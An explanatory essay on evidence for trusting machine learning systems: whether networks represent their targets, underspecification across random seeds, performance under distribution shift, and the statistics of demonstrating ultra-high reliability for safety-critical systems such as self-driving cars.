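Machine learning researchers often say that a network contains representations, meaning patterns of internal activity that help it do its task. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns that readers easily confuse this with the claim that the patterns stand for features of the world.

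Duede accepts that a network represents its target in a broad sense, since an input may stand for someone's height and an output for her risk of disease. It is less clear whether the parts of the network between input and output represent anything. In an ordinary regression equation, nearly every term stands for something in the target. At the other extreme are models such as the lattice gas, in which particles hop around a grid in discrete steps. It reproduces the large-scale flow of fluids, but its grid does not represent the structure of water. Duede places neural networks near this extreme because we have no good reason to think that their inner parts stand for particular features of their targets.

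Duede considers several reasons people have given for thinking otherwise. In one study, materials scientists trained a network to predict a property of chemical compounds, and reported that its early layers grouped elements as the periodic table does, while later layers captured interactions between elements. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layers contained knowledge of chemistry. Saliency maps don't settle such questions either, because each map covers only one image. A map that highlights an eagle's beak doesn't show that the network recognises eagles in general by their beaks. Some networks rely instead on the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Training the same network again can also change what every unit contributes.

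This is an argument from missing evidence, so better methods for examining networks could overturn it. Those methods would have to solve the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose one pattern of activity in SMIRK's detector appears whenever a pedestrian is in view. Every pedestrian in its data was upright, so the pattern might stand for "pedestrian" or for "upright human shape". If a signpost sometimes triggers it too, we could call that an error or say the pattern stands for "pedestrian or signpost". A correlation between the pattern and what is in view can't settle which reading is right, because all of them fit the same data.

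Whether the pattern stands for pedestrians or upright shapes matters when someone is lying in the road, because only the first reading gives some reason to expect the pattern to appear. On a popular view in philosophy, a state stands for whatever it has the function of tracking, and that function depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. Landau and Keren therefore recommend tracing how later parts of a network use a pattern and how that use contributes to success or failure. This would be more informative than another correlation, but if the detector has only had to find upright people, its successes may still fit both readings.

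### Theory in the architecture

Kieval suggests looking for support in a network's design. AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has to estimate the distances between their building blocks, called amino acids. Any three points A, B and C in space must satisfy the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

The designers built this constraint into the network's architecture, the arrangement of its components. They didn't say what each parameter stands for, but they used knowledge of the target to limit what the parameters could learn. Kieval calls this "indirect characterisation" and argues that it gives people some reason to believe the network has learned real structure that will hold in new cases. This warrant is defeasible, meaning that later evidence can overturn it. A general-purpose network applied with little regard for the subject provides a weaker warrant,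 even if it predicts equally well.

This gives an assurance case something specific to cite, but it justifies only the claims that the theory covers. A protein model can satisfy the triangle inequality and still predict the wrong shape, since many wrong shapes are geometrically possible. Kieval also doesn't measure how much difference such constraints make, which would require comparing constrained and general-purpose networks on cases unlike their training data. The idea suits protein prediction better than pedestrian detection, because no theory of how people look to a camera is as exact as geometry.

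### Arguing from success

Good predictions may themselves be evidence that a network represents its target. Philosophers who believe that successful scientific theories are roughly true often argue that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) extends this "no miracles" argument to AI systems such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. It concludes that such a system probably contains "quasi-representations", things that would count as representations if they were about something. The paper presents this conclusion as weaker and more plausible than its authors' earlier claim that successful systems contain accurate representations.

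Probability theory shows what the argument needs. Let S mean that a network predicts successfully and R that it represents how its target works. Then:

P(R | S) = P(S | R) · P(R) / [P(S | R) · P(R) + P(S | not R) · P(not R)]

Suppose that 90% of networks that represent their targets succeed, as do 10% of networks that don't represent them. If half of all networks represent their targets, a successful network has a 90% chance of representing its target. If 5% do, the chance falls to 32%. The argument therefore needs an estimate of what share of networks represent their targets. Defenders can get one from the overall success rate. With these figures, a success rate of 14% would imply that 5% of networks represent their targets.

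The figure of 10% is harder to defend. Flexible networks can exploit any regularity in their data, so they may often succeed without an accurate model of the target. If half of the networks without such a model succeeded, success would be weak evidence that a network has one. Experiments can test how often such networks succeed, but only if researchers already know exactly how the target works.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

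Planets make a good test because science has two ways to predict them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and ocean tides.

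For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million parameters and predicted the next coordinates from earlier coordinates alone. On systems that were not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

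The researchers then tested the network on a new task, reasoning that a learner who already understands a subject needs only a few examples to pick up a related skill. They trained it a little further on the true force at 1% of the points along the planets' orbits in our solar system. Its predictions of the force at the remaining points were poor.

Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used software to find the formula that best matched its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simpler method the true positions, speeds and masses, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

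Part of this test may have been unfair, because an orbit gives very little information about the planet's own mass. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so the network could have got the strength of the force wrong even if it represented gravity correctly. But the network also failed in the test on our solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference, and in a version where each system contained two bodies of roughly similar mass.

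An astronomer could therefore rely on this network to predict a planet's next position in a system like those it was trained on, but not to calculate the force on that planet. Its near-perfect predictions were no evidence that it had learned Newton's law, though it may have learned something else that was true of orbits.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that similar networks can learn either Kepler's account or Newton's. They traced part of the earlier failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clusters, and without accurate distances it could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance.

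Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks more robust. They varied how many past positions a network could use. To see what each network had learned, they used a linear probe, which estimates a chosen quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The table gives the R² of these estimates.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Error in predicted positions |
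| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

A network with only two positions has to do something like Newton's calculation. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt²

It can get the first two terms from its inputs but has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along the curve. This gives better predictions because noise in any single position matters less.

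Anyone choosing between these networks by test score would therefore pick the one that encodes gravity less accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the underlying mechanism can handle situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. The equation suggests they are only partly right. If an asteroid knocked a planet onto a new orbit, the two-position network would need only two new observations to predict the planet's motion correctly again, whereas the other would continue to use positions from the old orbit. But every star in the training data had the same mass, and the two-position network can't infer a star's mass from two positions, so it would calculate the wrong force near a heavier star.

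So we should ask which features of the target a network has captured, because each feature supports trust in different untested cases. The experiment also gives Kieval's view some support, because restricting the network to recent positions, a constraint taken from physics, changed what the network learned.

To use a probe, researchers have to know what to look for, which is easy with gravity but difficult when nobody has a theory of the target. Vafa and colleagues add that when several quantities can be calculated from a network's activity, a probe can't show which of them the network uses, so they tested the network's behaviour on new tasks. But a network might contain useful information that a little extra training fails to bring out, so neither method is conclusive on its own.

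### What capable agents must encode

A system that pursues many different goals may need to know more about its surroundings than one that only predicts. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent accepts goals of up to n steps and that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

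Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out a model of its environment. Suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. We have the robot push the door 100 times and let it choose between two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it chose. A competent robot will choose the second goal when k is 50 and the first when k is 90, and it will switch when k is close to 70.

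If P is the true probability that an action has some result and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door jams dangerously once in 1,000 attempts, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent that met the assumptions might still treat the danger as impossible. The agent would have to be competent at goals with more than 2,200 steps to bring the maximum error to 0.001.

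The theorem is also difficult to use as evidence of safety, because it assumes that the agent does well on every goal of a given length, including a vast number of untested cases. However, an estimate outside the bound would prove that the agent falls short on some goal. The theorem doesn't apply to SMIRK's detector or the orbit networks, which don't choose between goals. It also doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action, which Richens and colleagues show can do well without a world model. Finally, it assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which is rarely true on a street, where a parked van can hide a child.

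### The dispute over language models

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers disagree about whether this gives it a world model or a large collection of shortcuts. Some evidence favours a world model. Liu and colleagues cite research that recovered a map of the world from a language model's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues cite studies in which language models inferred facts from hints scattered across their training data and then used them in other tasks. But they also cite a 2025 finding that language models make inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when it is written in different ways.

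Researchers often study this question with the board game Othello, because they can compare a network's behaviour with the true state of the board. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games. The networks received only lists of moves, but the move each one ranked highest was legal about 90% of the time.

To find out whether the networks kept track of the board, the researchers gave every board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. They trained each network on 100 labelled examples, then checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, and an otherwise identical network that had not been trained on games scored 0.71. Training on games raised the scores of the other four types of network, but it made all five types worse at telling different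 boards apart.

The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. It had kept the information its original task required. That information was less useful for new questions, such as which player had more pieces. Networks that tracked the board better also did better on such questions.

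Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is reliably connected to the target, and supports good predictions. He thinks that deep learning systems often achieve this, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it does not match the target's structure neatly and does little to unify different facts under common principles. This description fits the results above, and a network that predicts legal moves without representing the board is a small example.

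The Othello and orbit networks are tiny compared with current language models, and each learned from a single kind of data. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about systems trained on physics textbooks, computer code and millions of conversations. The theorem about agents gives a reason to expect broader training to help, since a shortcut that works for only one task is less useful to a system that must do many.

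In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a more ambitious argument, the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They measured which inputs different networks represent as similar, and found that these similarities matched more closely between larger and better networks, even when one had learned from images and the other from text. They suggested that the networks' representations were all converging on the structure of reality.

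Landau and Keren reply that agreement doesn't show what the networks represent, because two networks could organise their inputs in the same way by relying on the same misleading correlation. They also describe a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger networks provide more opportunities for chance similarities and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this. The networks' close neighbours still partly matched, which suggests that the networks learn some of the same useful structure.

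None of this supports a single verdict on whether language models have world models, and an assurance case wouldn't need one. If a model encodes where cities are, that is some reason to trust its estimate of the distance between two towns that its training data never mentioned together, but no reason to trust what it says about drug doses.

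## Whether models with equal test scores behave alike in use

The two-position and 100-position orbit networks learned different things because researchers gave them different inputs. Networks can also differ when developers change nothing, because training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. If the seed affects how a model behaves in use but not its test score, developers can't tell from the score which kind of model they have.

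### Many solutions to one training problem

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. Let F be the family of functions that training can search, and R_P(f) the expected error of a function f on the training distribution P. The functions that do about as well as possible form a set:

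F* = {f ∈ F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

R_min is the lowest error in the family, and ε is a difference too small to matter. How large ε should be depends on the application, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) explains. Statisticians call a collection similar to F* a "Rashomon set". A training process is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This causes harm when those members behave differently on data not drawn from P. Training and held-out tests both measure error on P, so neither gives a reason to choose one member over another.

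Underspecification and a mismatch between training and use are different causes of failure. One network for diagnosing skin cancer had the mismatch problem, because it relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Ink predicts cancer in the training and test records, so a network that ignored it would score worse on the held-out test, and retraining with a new seed would produce the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a network without the fault can score just as well, so it is a matter of luck whether developers get one with the fault.

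The two problems have different remedies. Developers can correct a mismatch only by changing the data or accepting a lower score on the old test. If the problem is underspecification, they can add a requirement with little or no loss in score. D'Amour and colleagues found preliminary support for this in a network that predicts kidney injury. When they retrained it without the time of day, a signal that might not carry over to other hospitals, it scored as well as before.

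### One growth rate, two epidemics

The clearest example in the paper has only two parameters. A standard model of an epidemic tracks how many of N people are susceptible (S) and how many are infected (I):

dS/dt = −β · I · S/N

dI/dt = β · I · S/N − I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately.

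Infections peak when each infected person passes the disease to exactly one other. If R = βD is the number each would infect at the start, this happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R. Solving the equations gives the share of people infected at that moment:

1 − (1 + ln R)/R

Two diseases with the same early growth can therefore have very different peaks:

| β | D | Early growth per day | R | Infected at the peak |
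| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |

In a city of a million people, the epidemic would peak at about 300,000 simultaneous infections in one case and 45,000 in the other. D'Amour and colleagues ran a simulation in which the equations were exactly right, and the forecast peaks still differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D (the average duration of infection) where the parameter search started.

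Groundwater modellers face the same ambiguity when two models predict the same result for a dye test. In epidemiology, another kind of measurement can resolve it. Doctors can follow some patients to find out how long they stay infectious, and epidemiologists who advise governments use such data.

### A thousand genetic predictors

Real data can also leave developers free to choose among models that perform equally well. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, in clusters, so it is hard to tell which variant in a cluster affects the trait and which merely accompanies it. Developers usually keep one variant from each cluster.

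D'Amour and colleagues used records from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each from a different random selection of genetic variants. The scores were about equally accurate on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the team classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 no relation. A score built from a standard tool's selection was slightly more accurate than the random ones on the British participants and no better on the other group. Choosing the score that was most accurate on British participants was therefore hardly better than choosing at random for use elsewhere.

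### Fifty copies of one classifier

The team also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The team compared these copies with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million other images, varying only the last stage of BiT's training. They tested both models on distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

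| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. With 50,000 images, chance would account for only about 0.2 points of that spread. A copy's score on the standard images was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones.

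But the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, while the copies' scores differed by only a few points. Retraining until a good copy turned up would not have produced a classifier that worked well on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues reply that their method understates the problem, because changing the seed explores only a small part of F*. Developers also make many other arbitrary choices, such as how fast to adjust the parameters.

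Models with equal scores can also disagree about individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the standard images on average, and for 51% of those in ObjectNet.

### Stress tests

A stress test checks a trained model on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues use three types: stratified, shifted and contrastive.

A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups and compares the scores. The team trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions and measured each copy's accuracy by skin type. For one type, with 798 cases, the copies' accuracy differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because the team checked four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

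In a shifted test, the data differ from the training data in a known way, as the pixelated photographs do. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. Two of the copies predicted risks that matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but their results differed markedly for the new one.

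Contrastive tests change one feature of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. In one study, researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT, then trained each one further in 20 different ways to judge how similar two sentences are. They tested whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each occupation was 0.7 in some copies and 0.3 in others. All the copies had similar scores on the ordinary test, so a model didn't need to rely heavily on these stereotypes to be accurate.

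This kind of test requires someone to know which changes to the input should not affect a model's decisions. In another contrastive test, the team moved patients' records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that are not used to diagnose kidney injury. Two networks that differed only in their random seeds each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients. But kidney function varies over the day, and the removed tests contain some information about a patient's health, so a few of the changed decisions may have been correct.

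### Accuracy on the line

Other experiments suggest that ordinary test scores are a much better guide. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and shifted data. In most cases the models fell close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

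The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%. The numbers a and b depend on the pair of datasets but hardly at all on the model.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² of the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | A new collection of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
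| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Where this pattern holds, developers can choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to be the best, or nearly the best, on the shifted data too.

These results conflict less with those from the 50 classifiers than they seem to, because Miller and colleagues compared good models with bad ones, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were equally good. Suppose accuracy on shifted data has a standard deviation of 15 points across all the models, but only 2 points among models with the same score on familiar data. Then R² is 1 − (2/15)², or about 0.98. The line is good evidence that a model with 90% accuracy will do better than one with 70%, but it gives a company little help in choosing between several models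 that all score 90%.

### When the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not follow a clear line. They trained models to recognise breast cancer in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital that stained and photographed its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained when the team averaged the accuracy of each type of model over ten training runs.

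Simplified mathematical models suggest why some shifts are so much worse. Miller and colleagues consider a shift in a random direction in data with many dimensions. Such a shift has little to do with the features that any one classifier relies on, so it affects all classifiers in much the same way, and they stay close to a line. D'Amour and colleagues instead chose the direction. In a simple network, they could find a small shift that tripled the error of one copy while hardly affecting another with the same test score. So the line should fail when a shift changes the features on which equally good models differ, and hold otherwise. The colour of a tissue stain may be one such feature.

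Models that score better on familiar data can even score worse on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when training data contain both wrong labels and irrelevant features, and proves it for simple linear classifiers.

A strong overall correlation can also hide groups of cases in which the correlation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from a different hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on all the new images was 0.86. They then used software to search for new images on which the correlation reversed, and found 55,000, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. The models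 that were more accurate on familiar images must therefore have gained enough on the remaining 23% to outweigh their losses on the majority.

A search for the worst subset tends to find something bad, but Salaudeen and colleagues checked their selection on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets and the hardest images did not show the reversal. The size of the effect depended heavily on the dataset. In a test that moved from photographs and paintings to sketches, only a subset of about 6% showed a clear reversal. To find such a subset, the team needed correct labels for the new hospital's images, which a buyer usually lacks before using a model. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting scores on shifted data and found that they too failed when a misleading feature was strongly associated with the answer in some groups.

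### Large pretrained models

Large language models first learn from a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 6,000 saved versions of language models and compared each one's loss on different sets of text and questions. Models pretrained on the same text fell on nearly the same curve, even when their sizes, seeds and training settings differed. Changing the text moved the curve substantially. The pretraining text therefore affects average loss far more than the seed does.

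In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike late in training, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was weakest for rare words and for words that carry most of the meaning, so an average over all words overstates how well the models agree on these words.

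Differences that hardly affect a model's pretraining loss can matter a great deal after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. For *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were all within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning questions involved either only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, and the final test mixed the two.

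On new questions of the familiar kind, the median model was 89% accurate. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Two of those 15 were in the tenth of models with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as a random tenth would include.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. When they trained a poor model to reproduce a good model's internal activity, its accuracy on mixed questions rose to about 28%. Training it to imitate the good model's outputs left its accuracy at 7%. This is direct evidence that two models can give very similar answers on familiar material but still differ in what they can learn next. The models were tiny and their world was artificial, but the researchers got a similar result from activity in the later layers of two real language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters,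 which are still small by current standards.

Some behaviours are much more stable than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. With three different seeds, the models always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length, but the share of questions on which a model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also varied so much that the researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

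Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that leading models with comparable accuracy on two difficult sets of questions disagreed on 16% to 38% of them. This matters to people who treat equal scores as a reason to swap one model for another. Social scientists, for example, use such models to label data, and when Yang and Wang repeated published studies with a different model doing the labelling, some estimated effects changed by more than 80% and a few changed sign. Disagreement between models from different companies is not evidence of underspecification in any one training process, because the models differ in their data and design as well as their seeds.

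### What a stress test adds

A stress test helps developers choose between models that score the same on the ordinary test. Measuring D serves the same purpose for the epidemic forecast. If several pedestrian detectors score the same on clear images, a test in fog may show that one is much safer in those conditions.

A model's score on one test may reveal little about how it performs under other conditions. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. One model scored 86% on one of these collections and 50%, no better than guessing, on another. After allowing for scores on data similar to the training data, the team found no consistent relation between scores on different collections.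 Scores on the same two collections could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another.

A stress test result also applies only to the particular trained model that developers tested. D'Amour and colleagues warn against treating it as a property of the design or the training method. This matters for products that companies retrain regularly or adjust for each customer, as Epic does with its sepsis model. A retrained version may match the old version's score on ordinary tests but fail a stress test that the old version passed, so an assurance case that relies on the earlier result needs a new test.

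Developers can also train several copies of a model and look for cases on which they disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small number of copies can give a reasonable estimate of how often they disagree, if developers vary the training data as well as the seed. If a person's loan or diagnosis depends on the seed, that is a good reason to ask a human to decide. Averaging the copies' answers is less reliable, because a carefully chosen single copy may do better under stress than an average that includes bad copies.

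Agreement among copies is weaker evidence, since they can share a fault. Every copy of the skin cancer network would probably have learned to rely on the ink. Fifty copies of SMIRK's detector might differ in whether they detect someone lying in the road, but its developers would discover this only if a test included such a person.

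## How much evidence rare and unforeseen conditions demand

Developers can run a system in ordinary use and wait for rare events to reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The rarer the failures need to be, the longer developers have to wait, and for the most dangerous failures the wait is often too long to be practical.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

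(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who see no failures can't conclude that p is zero, but they can reject values of p that would have made a clean run unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a car stops correctly at 1,000 randomly chosen junctions, testers can be 95% confident that it fails at no more than about 3 in 1,000.

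Medical researchers use the same rule when none of n patients has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, warns them to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for the side effect, because a harm that nobody would have noticed also gives a count of zero.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a failure to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers in 2013.

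| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles and would take the fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish that a car is safe before it goes on sale.

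### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities ask for much more. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

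In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a slightly stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can seldom afford more than ten.

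Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others,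 so if one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one and another version is more likely to fail too. Engineers also can't measure the joint failure rate by testing the three versions together, because joint failures that happen once in ten million hours would take over 1,000 years to appear.

Software that seldom has to act is easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it, testers could run ten billion hours' worth of inputs in about 16 months. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so its testers can't save time this way.

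Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for British nuclear power stations never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

### What a clean run promises

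The rule of three puts a limit on the failure rate, but someone deciding whether to rely on a system may want to know how long it will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and calculates how evidence should change them. They assume that failures occur at a constant rate and that the observer starts out thinking every possible rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is

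t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000, and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million hours.

They admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they also ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer had to start out 46% confident and the test raised that to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test.

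A good record with earlier products gives less support than one might expect. If all n products made with a company's method have been reliable enough, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the next one will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

Bridge builders have a better source of confidence because they understand how loads affect a structure. They can make it stronger than it needs to be and expect it to survive ordinary traffic. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of a measurable stress, so it is hard to define a safety margin for it. The same is true of trained networks, unless someone can show that the network has captured how its target works.

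### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations apply only if future use resembles the trials and the system doesn't change. Discussing the RAND figures, Strigini repeated that the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

A change in the mix of conditions can undo most of what a long test established. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and one mile in 1,000 is foggy. The fleet has driven only 275,000 miles in fog, so by the rule of three, its death rate in fog could be as high as about 1 in 92,000 miles, a thousand times the human average for all conditions. If fog stays that rare, this hardly matters, because the limit on the overall rate still holds. But if the company expands to a city where one mile in 50 is foggy, its record is consistent with about 22 deaths per 100 million miles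 from fog alone.

Fixing a software fault creates a new system, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the fix may introduce a worse fault. The only way they see to become confident in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. Developers also can't expect testing to find most of the faults. In a study of some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

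### The record of Waymo's cars

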